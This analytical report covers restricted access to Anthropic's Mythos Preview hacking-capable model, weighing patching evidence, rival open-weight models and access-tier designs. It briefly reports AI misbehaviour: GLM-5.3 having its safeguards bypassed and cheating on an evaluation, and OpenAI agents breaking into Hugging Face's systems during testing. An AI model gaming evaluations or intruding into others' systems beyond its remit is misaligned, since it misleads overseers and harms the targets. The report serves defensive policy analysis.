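By this measure, the April breach came at the worst possible time. On launch day, Carlini and colleagues wrote that software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found, so the partners' work had barely begun. In the game, a hostile group with access to Mythos Preview for two weeks would have only an 8% chance of building an exploit for a given flaw, because it would need to find the flaw in the first week (a 31% chance) and build the exploit in the second (a 26% chance). The speeds Xiao and colleagues measured suggest the real danger was much greater.

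In the game, though, a leak matters only if it makes an attacker more capable. If the Discord group was harmless, the partners kept their full head start despite the breach. A criminal group with one day of access that month could have done more damage than the hobbyists did in two weeks, because it would have used the model to attack systems that nobody had yet had time to patch.

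## What the head start delivered and how long it lasted

On the day the Discord group reportedly got in, software makers had patched almost none of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The head start was worth having only if software makers fixed many more before attackers had a model as good. Public records now cover the first six months of that work, and in late August a Chinese company published the weights of a similar model, so we can estimate how much the head start achieved and how long it lasted.

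### Thirteen firms with the model and 267 without it

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, gives the most detailed estimate. Mosk collected 177,104 flaws disclosed between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all from an international catalogue that gives each one an identifier. He compared 13 firms that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that did not. The 13 were the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the 267 could have joined.

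The two groups differ in many ways, so Mosk compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If the partners' disclosures tripled after the launch while the Chinese firms' rose by half, the method would credit the model with a doubling. His main equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having far more software than a router maker. The month effect accounts for changes that affected all firms at once. Access is 1 if the firm had Mythos Preview that month and 0 otherwise, so β measures the change that came with the model. Mosk put β at 0.784, a rise of about 120%. Before the launch, an average partner had disclosed 29 flaws a month, and the model added about 36.

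The extra flaws included serious ones, with high-impact flaws rising about two and a half times. The median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the partners were not clearing out old reports. Flaws credited to a partner's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32.

Many companies also pay outside researchers to report flaws. These researchers did not have the model and now had to compete with company teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they seem to have switched software rather than quit. That would spread some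 of the benefit to companies outside the programme. But the numbers are small, as researchers who had worked mostly on partners' software each reported about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of that fall may continue an earlier trend.

### How much of the rise came from Mythos

Anthropic chose its partners from among the largest technology firms in the United States, and they might have found more flaws in 2026 even without Mythos Preview. Mosk's method works only if, without the programme, their disclosures would have grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms'.

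Several of his checks support this assumption. The two groups did not clearly diverge in the months before the partners got the model. When Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect. Leaving out any one partner changed the result little. China controls how its firms disclose flaws, so a crackdown on disclosure could have made the partners look better by comparison. But published flaws in Chinese products rose after the launch, from about 157 a month to 193.

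A more serious problem is that the Chinese firms had none of Anthropic's models, not even those on public sale. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and was already good at finding bugs. When Mosk accounted for Opus separately, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from 120% to about 63%. That may be too low, because the launch partners already had Mythos Preview in March and this calculation attributes the March rise to Opus.

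Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Intel and Fortinet, which could buy the public models. Here the rise was only about 40%, and the estimate is less precise. The comparison covers just the two months after the launch, because Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June and some of the 26 may have been among them. Some may have had access from the start, since Anthropic never named the 40-odd additional organisations it admitted in April. In its May progress report, Anthropic said Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before, which suggests that Oracle was one of them. If so, the comparison understates the effect.

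"Between 40% and 120%" is therefore a safer summary than "more than doubled". Even a 40% gain is substantial for a two-month-old programme.

### Fewer attacks per flaw, but not fewer attacks

Publishing more flaws can also help attackers, because many users are slow to install patches. Mosk checked two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one kept by the US agency CISA and the other by the security firm VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

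The share of the partners' published flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number exploited did not change. Before the launch, the partners published about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.9%. If the partners publish twice as many flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls below 1% even though nobody has prevented an attack. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established", partly because only 13 firms had the model.

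Attackers weren't using the extra flaws, and publishing them did not set off a wave of attacks. If the partners were also finding flaws before attackers could, the number of zero-days used against their products should eventually fall. It has not fallen yet, but Mosk notes that attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days used from April to September before the launch. The partners see only about four a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect this soon.

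The April breach falls within the period he studied. If the source's dates are right, outsiders had the model from launch day. Recorded attacks on the partners' products did not rise afterward, which is weak evidence against the idea that a hostile group obtained the model and mass-produced exploits with it.

Mosk's results are only weak evidence about the breach, because he did not examine it and assumed that attackers had no access to Mythos. The catalogues list only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and a careful intruder would quietly use a zero-day on a few valuable targets. His figures are also too imprecise to reveal a small group's work. They rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners, which would be six or seven more exploited flaws a month, but not a moderate rise. Because he compared the partners with other firms, he would also miss an intruder who attacked both equally.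 A group that only built websites would not appear in these catalogues, so the data are consistent with the source's account but do not confirm it.

### Thousands of reports and about 200 fixes

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the patching record is much less encouraging. Volunteers maintain many such projects. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of those flaws, according to figures quoted on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026).

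In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these reports. He counted 202 fixed flaws in 113 projects, fewer than the entries Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

These counts are rough. The ledger shows only the fixes Anthropic knows about, and maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. The number of reports is uncertain too. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the totals dropped on 2 November because the company found many duplicates and stopped counting them. Some of the remaining reports may also be wrong. Garrity cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the five flaws Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

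Anthropic's dashboard shows another queue before reports reach the maintainers. The model had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 flaws after this review and another 3,225 directly, with a warning that these might include false positives. The 202 fixes Garrity counted come to about 4% of those 5,087 reports, compared with 6% in May. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can send reports. Sending them directly avoids that limit but leaves the checking to the maintainers.

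Mosk, by contrast, found that the partners fixed flaws as fast as before. He used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' discoveries to software makers and notes when each maker ships a fix. His estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also passed on fixes for the partners' flaws as quickly as before, usually within a day.

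Both findings can be true because they concern different flaws and different people. Mosk measured large companies with paid security teams, whereas much of Anthropic's ledger concerns small projects. His data also cover only flaws that somebody eventually fixed and disclosed. Those fixes could be as fast as ever while the backlog of unfixed flaws grows, and his data would miss the backlog.

The large companies also appear to have had a backlog of undisclosed flaws. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms it covers, and at that rate publishing 10,000 flaws would take 21 months. The comparison is loose, since the 10,000 came from all the partners and not just those 13, but it suggests that much of what Mythos Preview found was still unpublished,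 and perhaps unrepaired, in the autumn.

Firefox is a better case. Its maker, Mozilla, found 271 flaws in the browser with Mythos Preview. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one triggered by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table on a web page. Automated testing had missed it for years. But several of the 271 flaws are not enough on their own to break into a computer. They only help an attacker escape from the sandbox, the restricted part of Firefox that displays web pages, and the attacker would first need a separate flaw to take control inside it.

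### How long the lead lasted

The head start ended when attackers could get a model about as good as Mythos Preview without its restrictions. The clearest comparison uses ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test with 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the flawed software and the patch, and scores points for each stage of an attack it completes, from triggering the flaw to running any program on the target. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran or helped run all but the last of the tests below.

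| Model | Month in 2026 | Open weights | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | No | 57.2 | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April | No | 40.7 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Yes | 21.4 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | Yes | 32 | AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Yes | 54.4 | Z.ai, its developer |

The average scores understate how far ahead Mythos Preview was in April. It achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 flaws, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on one, according to the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*.

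In early summer, a long lead over open-weight models seemed likely. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models, both Chinese, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but on the institute's 32-step simulated attack it did only as well as the older Opus 4.5. The institute warned that no one could predict from these results whether open-weight models would make the same sudden jump as Mythos Preview.

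Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got closer in July. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview in April. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company was worried enough about the model's hacking skill to delay publishing the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use it first. Anyone could then download the model, about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the best head start was 24 weeks.

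Whether GLM-5.3 fully matches Mythos Preview is a close call. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that similarly capable models "have now arrived". They bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous, but also an interest in saying its own model is still ahead.

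GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview. The 54.4 comes from *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for the model, and Z.ai's results may run slightly high, since its tests gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4 and CAISI had found 21.4. On ExploitGym, a larger test, GLM-5.3 built exploits for 130 of 869 flaws, with six hours for each. Mythos Preview had managed 157 of 898 in an earlier study, under different conditions. Cheating may also have inflated GLM-5.3's scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the evaluation firm Irregular found the model could carry out multistage attacks but cheated to get correct answers in a separate evaluation.

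An index from the research group Epoch AI is harder to interpret. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Counting back from that date gives a point around the launch of Mythos Preview, but counting back from GLM-5.3's release points to Opus 4.6 instead. On balance, attackers who could run a very large model had something close to Mythos Preview by the end of August, so the head start over them lasted a little under five months.

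Meanwhile the closed models kept improving. Shah's report describes a stronger May version of Mythos Preview. In Z.ai's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5 on ExploitBench. By late October its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was tied with Claude Opus 5.5 for first place on Epoch's index of general ability, according to Mantell and Stewart. So defenders who can use the newest closed models without their public safeguards probably have a new lead. If the gap Barry measured holds, each such lead will last six or seven months.

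### Whether small models could already find the same flaws

Some critics argued that the head start had been small to begin with, and that restricting Mythos Preview therefore protected nobody. They pointed to an April test in which the security company AISLE gave small, freely available models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Several of the models recognised the problem.

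The test gave the small models the flawed lines, so they did not have to search a large program for them as Anthropic's model did. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a dangerous flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but also flags 5% of sound functions will raise about 500 false alarms along with the real one, and someone would have to check them all.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, also set out to test whether other models could find flaws without being told where to look. Its author, who suspected that Anthropic was holding Mythos back because it was expensive to run, collected nine flaws that the model had found and restored each program to its state before the repair. Several models could identify all nine when pointed straight at them, which partly supports the critics. But the author included a flaw only if Claude Opus could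 recognise it with that help, so the test left out any flaw that was beyond Opus.

Larger open-weight models have made the critics' claim about finding flaws more plausible. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported in July that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Mythos on targeted flaw-finding tasks. Z.ai's figures also support the claim. The eight models it compared all scored between 77 and 85 on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws. Scores varied far more on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn flaws into attacks, with models from the same developers ranging from 24 to 78.

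Defenders can often repair a flaw without building an exploit, so many of them could have done useful work in April with models already on sale. That weakens the case for restricting Mythos Preview to vetted partners. But attackers need exploits, and Mythos Preview had a large lead in building them, which strengthens the case for restricting it.

### Distillation and practice

A rival can catch up faster through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model a large number of problems, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the work of finding good solutions from scratch and requires only ordinary access to the stronger model, not its weights.

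The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's work, and wrote that Kimi K3's results fit the accusation. K3 scored 88.3 on one general programming test, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 88.8, but was far behind the leading models at building exploits. A model copied from public American ones might well show this pattern, because their safeguards block many hacking requests and leave few such answers to copy. However, a model that was never trained to hack would show the same pattern.

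If distillation (training a model on another model's answers) helps rivals catch up, restricting access protects the lead by keeping the best answers from them. Unauthorized access to the hosted model can then shorten the lead even if the weights stay secure. The Discord group had enough access to collect answers, but answers from two weeks of building simple websites would teach another model little about exploits.

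GLM-5.3 probably depended more on practice. Z.ai says that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. According to Axios, the company let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai calls the skill "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected, which plays down how deliberate the training was. Practice works well for hacking because it is easy to check whether an exploit works, so the model can learn from the result without a better model to copy. In about two months, the ExploitBench score more than doubled from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Toner had warned that a new technique might suddenly make existing models much better at hacking, and no restriction on Mythos Preview could have prevented this.

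### What was still unrepaired in August

When the weights of GLM-5.3 became public, maintainers had fixed only about 200 of the flaws in Anthropic's open-source ledger. The large partners had fixed far more, but probably not everything they had found. If Mythos-class models were as dangerous in the hands of malicious users as Anthropic had suggested, serious harm should have followed.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open AI models, saw little sign of it after more than a month. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos itself had leaked in April. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He still expected expensive disruption for software companies, but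 not a collapse of public infrastructure.

We can learn less about April from his evidence than he suggests. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, the largest software makers had been repairing their products for almost five months, so the head start may partly explain why September was quiet. It was also early to judge, because Mosk found that evidence of attacks on Chinese products, mostly routers and cameras, typically appears about six months after a flaw is published.

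Users can remain exposed for a time even after a flaw is fixed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examined the period after Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix but before Firefox users receive the update. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes and built an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as they opened a web page. This took about $1,000 of computing, and the method worked against six recent versions of Firefox. More time with a restricted model would not solve this problem. Mozilla would have to deliver each update sooner after publishing the fix, or hold back the code until the update is ready.

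## How wide access should be

The large software makers in Project Glasswing had almost five months to work with Mythos Preview before attackers could download something close to it. During that time, most of the world's defenders could install the partners' patches but could not use the model to search their own programs and settings. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools for cyberdefence. It had just raised the number of organisations with access to about 200. Each added organisation spreads the defence a little further but is also another place from which the model can leak.

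### The cost and benefit of one more member

Microsoft's programme for security firms, with its one confirmed leak and two suspected ones, gives a rough price for each addition. If partners in an AI programme leaked at the same rates, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be:

| Organisations with access | Counting only the confirmed Microsoft leak | Counting the suspected leaks too |
|---|---|---|
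| 50 | 4% | 10% |
| 120 | 8% | 23% |
| 200 | 13% | 35% |
| 2,000 | 76% | 99% |

Going from 50 organisations to 200 more than triples the risk of a leak, and with 2,000 a leak within a year becomes likely. Wider access adds less risk if the restriction only has to last a few months. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June had about three months before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public. At Microsoft's rates, 150 extra members add a 3% to 7% chance of a leak over those three months. None of these figures include vendors.

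Each addition to the list brings less benefit than the last, provided the developer starts with the makers of the most widely used software. When Microsoft repairs Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals outside Glasswing. A hospital with its own access to the model would mostly protect its own patients. By this reasoning, Anthropic should add members in order of how many people each would protect, and stop when the benefit of adding the next one no longer justifies the added risk.

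But suppliers' patches don't cover everything. A hospital may run programs that its own staff wrote, or may have left a connection open by mistake, and no supplier will look for those problems. A list ordered by reach therefore leaves the organisations with the least reach to find these weaknesses themselves.

### From 50 organisations to 200

In late April, Anthropic wanted to give access to about 70 organisations beyond the original 50 or so, but the White House objected. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and an administration official anonymously confirmed the objection to Bloomberg, as Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

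Computing power was one of two reasons that press reports give for the White House blocking wider access. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, officials feared that Anthropic could not serve more users without making the model less useful to the government, whose National Security Agency was already using it. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, was among those who believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson rejected this, telling Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

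The administration's other reason was security. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* lists potential misuse as the first of the two and adds that the Discord breach had made the government more anxious about any expansion. That is plausible, since Bloomberg had reported the breach only eight days before. But Lowenkron and Anderson mention the breach as background, and no official has publicly given it as a reason. The White House told the Journal only that it was balancing innovation and security.

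The two reasons lead to different policies. If the problem was capacity, Anthropic could expand the list as soon as it had more computers, even if its access controls were weak. If the problem was leaks, Anthropic would first have to show that it had fixed whatever failed in April.

The reports describe White House disagreement with the expansion, not an order against it, although some headlines said the White House had blocked it. Five weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. It said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand. Nobody has publicly explained whether or why the administration changed its mind.

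The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Many supplied code that other organisations rely on, and for most of the new partners Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, which is the right order, but Anthropic did not specify those requirements. They also apply to partners, while the April failure was on the vendor side.

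Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 arrived in less than three months. Anthropic therefore had less time than it expected to widen access step by step, which makes the choice of who got access first more important.

### The case against a short list

In June the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argued that tiered access was keeping capable models from defenders "not lucky enough to be selected" but not from attackers. Attackers could already download open-weight models that recognised some of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, so on this view tiered access mostly excluded people who obey rules.

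The first half of that argument was premature. The institute relied on AISLE's test, which gave small models the flawed code, so they did not have to search for it. It also cited a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and the public Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, but that benchmark measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Mythos Preview's large lead was in turning flaws into attacks, and in June no open-weight model came close to matching it there. By September, with GLM-5.3 available to anyone, the institute's claim was much closer to true.

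The two halves of the argument are also in tension. Excluded defenders would have lost little if free models were as good as Mythos Preview, because they could have downloaded one. If Mythos Preview was far better, exclusion hurt them, but giving attackers access would have hurt them too. Both halves can hold if an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find them all, because a weaker model might then be enough for the attacker but not for the defender. The institute does not make this point, which would improve its argument.

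Another reason to think that wide access favours defence is that a bank can run a model directly on its own source code, which gives it an advantage over an attacker with the same model. That advantage is real for programs the bank wrote, smaller for software whose suppliers keep the source code to themselves, and absent for open-source software, which both sides can read. Even when the bank finds a flaw first, somebody has to write, test and install the fix. For that reason, giving both sides a better model barely helped the defender in Landolt and colleagues' game.

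The institute has a stronger case when it complains that tiers favour large firms. Glasswing's launch partners were among the biggest technology companies in the world, and many of them were also in the vetted group that first received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. Starting with companies whose software is used everywhere makes sense for security. But some of those companies sell security products, and smaller competitors have to compete with them without access to the model.

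The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access concentrates power over AI in a few companies and government agencies, and draws money and attention away from patching and building sturdier systems. Its best example, though a small one, shows that a company can make mistakes in deciding who gets which answers without users knowing. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it silently passed some requests to a weaker model if it suspected the user of distillation. Researchers objected, and two days after the release Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

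The claim about neglected resilience is harder to accept as it stands. The think tank points to a proposed cut of $700 million to the US cyber agency CISA for 2027. That would weaken American defences, but a government can restrict a model and fund CISA at the same time, and nothing suggests that restricting Mythos led to the proposed cut. The think tank also concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but objects to making restriction the permanent answer.

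CISA became the best-known excluded defender because a Discord group was using the model while the agency reportedly had no access. Tech Brew made this its headline and asked why a programme meant to protect critical software had left CISA out. The comparison is embarrassing for Anthropic, but the two mistakes were separate. Keeping the group out required a working credential check, which would not have given CISA the invitation it needed. CISA's absence mattered because its job is to warn and help thousands of other organisations, so including it could have helped far more defenders than including most companies on the list. Tech Brew also noted that Anthropic had not published the full list, which makes it hard for outsiders to spot other omissions.

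Allied countries had a similar complaint, since the first group was mostly big American firms. The June expansion included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, among others, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TechCrunch and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. But by September, only American organisations could use the newest version. A hospital in Munich runs much the same software as one in Ohio, and attackers can reach both over the internet. The Stimson Center warns that countries that cannot count on American models may turn to Chinese ones.

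### What access is worth without people to use it

According to Ee and Kraprayoon, a place on the list would have done little for many of the excluded organisations. They call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations", which run important systems but have underinvested in security for years. Such organisations got by partly because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI attacks could quickly end that protection.

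Most of the work remains after a model finds flaws. Somebody has to decide which findings are real, test each fix and install it without stopping the service. Mistakes can do serious damage. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world. A utility also has to compete with banks for the few people who can do this work, and even if it raises salaries, new specialists take years to train. Security companies have little reason to build products for utilities, because the market is small and split among many buyers with different equipment.

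Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to organise something like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. The new programme would begin by deciding whom to help first. It could choose by reach and equip the security and cloud companies that already serve thousands of customers, or choose by consequence and start with energy, water, transport and communications. They suggest weighing how long a service would take to recover as well as how badly people need it. A well-protected power grid may be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days to restore.

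Some of the most important targets are products that many sectors use. According to figures Ee and Kraprayoon cite from the security firm Mandiant, the four flaws attackers exploited most often in 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, such as those that manage remote connections. Hardware would come next if there is capacity, because faulty chips can stay in use for decades.

The second task, called translation, is to turn a general model into a tool for a particular kind of organisation. Engineers could test the tool on a digital twin, a software copy of a physical control system, where a mistake doesn't cut off anyone's water. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on a project of this kind for hospitals. The last task is distribution, which includes sending engineers to work with staff at organisations that couldn't install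 the tools alone. Governments might also train people for this through a national service scheme.

This is a good argument that a longer list wouldn't be enough, but it doesn't show that the list was long enough, because some of the organisations outside it had plenty of skill. Fortinet, for example, makes network devices whose flaws the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon has used to enter critical networks, and it has its own engineers to fix them. Unlike its competitor Cisco, Fortinet was not a launch partner, although it may have been among the members Anthropic never named. Access was probably the main thing companies like that lacked, whereas it was one of several things a small hospital lacked.

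The proposal would also take time to carry out. Ee and Kraprayoon published it in June, less than three months before GLM-5.3, and a government could hardly have set up such a programme in that time. It would be more useful in preparing for the next model than in dealing with this one.

### Graded access for many users

OpenAI chose wider access from the start. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership scheme for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI added tiers that gave stronger capabilities to users who passed stricter verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive approach.

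Since August the programme has had two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the outer filters that screen the public's security requests. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work and that refuse far fewer requests. By 3 September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces" were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). One organisation may have several workspaces, so there could be fewer than 2,000 organisations, but the programme is clearly several times larger than Glasswing was after its June expansion.

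What a thief can do with a stolen credential depends on its tier. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. A stolen Red credential would therefore get a thief help with almost all requests of this kind, while a stolen Blue credential would provide hardly more than a public account.

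The 2% figure probably makes Blue look safer than it is. Blue is meant to help find flaws and analyse malware, which are both useful to attackers. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, the test of turning Chrome flaws into attacks. The Blue model clearly has the skill, and only its refusal of some requests limits it. Still, putting most users in the lower tier makes most of a developer's credentials less valuable to steal.

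OpenAI's figure of 2,000 doesn't separate Blue from Red, so the upper tier's exposure can't be calculated. If 100 organisations had Red access, Microsoft's leak rates would imply a 7% to 19% chance of a leak in a year.

OpenAI has also made credentials harder to lend or steal. Since 1 September it has required hardware security keys for all individual Daybreak accounts. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* allows a customer to give access only to its own staff who need it, requires it to report any suspected misuse immediately, and makes it responsible for everything done with its credentials. OpenAI can suspend the customer at its sole discretion. If a customer breaks the terms and somebody else suffers a loss, the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs without the usual limit on liability, which gives it a financial reason to control who has a login.

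These terms bind customers. If OpenAI gave an outside evaluator a credential and its server mistakenly accepted it for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the tiers would not stop the evaluator or the evaluator's friends from using the model. OpenAI also offers both tiers through Amazon's cloud, as it announced in *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), so the credential check has to work there too.

OpenAI also ended up restricting access to its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench. When OpenAI announced the model, only a handful of partners were to get its most advanced hacking capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. The public version handled defensive tasks such as reviewing code, and Daybreak users were to get more later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The two companies' philosophies differ less than their statements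 in April suggested, since both restrict access more as their models get more dangerous.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic moved in the other direction in June, when it began to offer one model under two names. Anyone can buy Fable, but automated classifiers check each request. If a request seems to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model answers instead and Anthropic tells the user so. Mythos is the same model with fewer of these limits, and only approved users can use it.

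Fable removes much of the pressure to widen access to Mythos. In April, a company that wanted Mythos Preview for ordinary programming had to be on the list of vetted partners or go without. Now it can buy Fable, and only people who need the hacking capabilities have to apply for Mythos. Fewer people need credentials that give access to those capabilities, though far more people use the model.

Someone who steals a Fable credential only gets free use of a model they could have paid to use, but the theft of a Mythos credential is about as serious as the theft of one for Mythos Preview was in April, and it becomes more serious as the models improve. Safeguards on public models can also fail, and a reported failure of Fable 5's safeguards led to the June export-control order.

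The split makes the check that apparently failed in April more important. Only people who already had some kind of special access, perhaps a few hundred, might have been able to open Mythos Preview then by guessing its name. If Anthropic made the same mistake between Fable and Mythos, every paying customer could try to open Mythos, and nobody would have to guess because both names are public. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has made that mistake.

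Classifiers sometimes block honest defenders by mistake because their requests look so much like an attacker's. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. By September, Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards on Fable and Mythos after customers complained, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Each relaxation helps some defenders but also lets through some requests that should be blocked. Approving more people for Mythos avoids that tradeoff but gives attackers more valuable credentials to steal.

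### Keeping the model inside the company

A developer can also keep the model internal, though that does not make it safe. Anthropic disclosed in August that it was using a model called "Model 2" heavily for its own coding and data generation and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

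If a developer gives no customers access to a model, attackers can still steal credentials from staff and vendors. These may be the most valuable credentials, since they often give access to versions without safeguards. The keys that an xAI employee published exposed unreleased models, and so did the April breach if Bloomberg's source was right.

A model can also cause harm without an outside intruder. OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal testing in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). No way of choosing customers would have prevented that break-in.

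Internal-only models can still help defenders if the developer searches other people's software and reports the flaws it finds. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber this way on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It found two flaws that an attacker could combine and reported them to Google, which issued a fix without needing the model. But a developer can only search code it can see, and it has to choose which programs to search. Organisations with unusual equipment and private settings would again be the last to get help.

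The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who has the full hacking capability | What a stolen credential yields | Main cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing in April | About 50 organisations | Most of what the model can do | Nearly everyone is left out |
| Trusted Access | Approved Red users, number unpublished | Blue: help with finding flaws, but few of the most dangerous requests. Red: almost everything | An application and identity checks |
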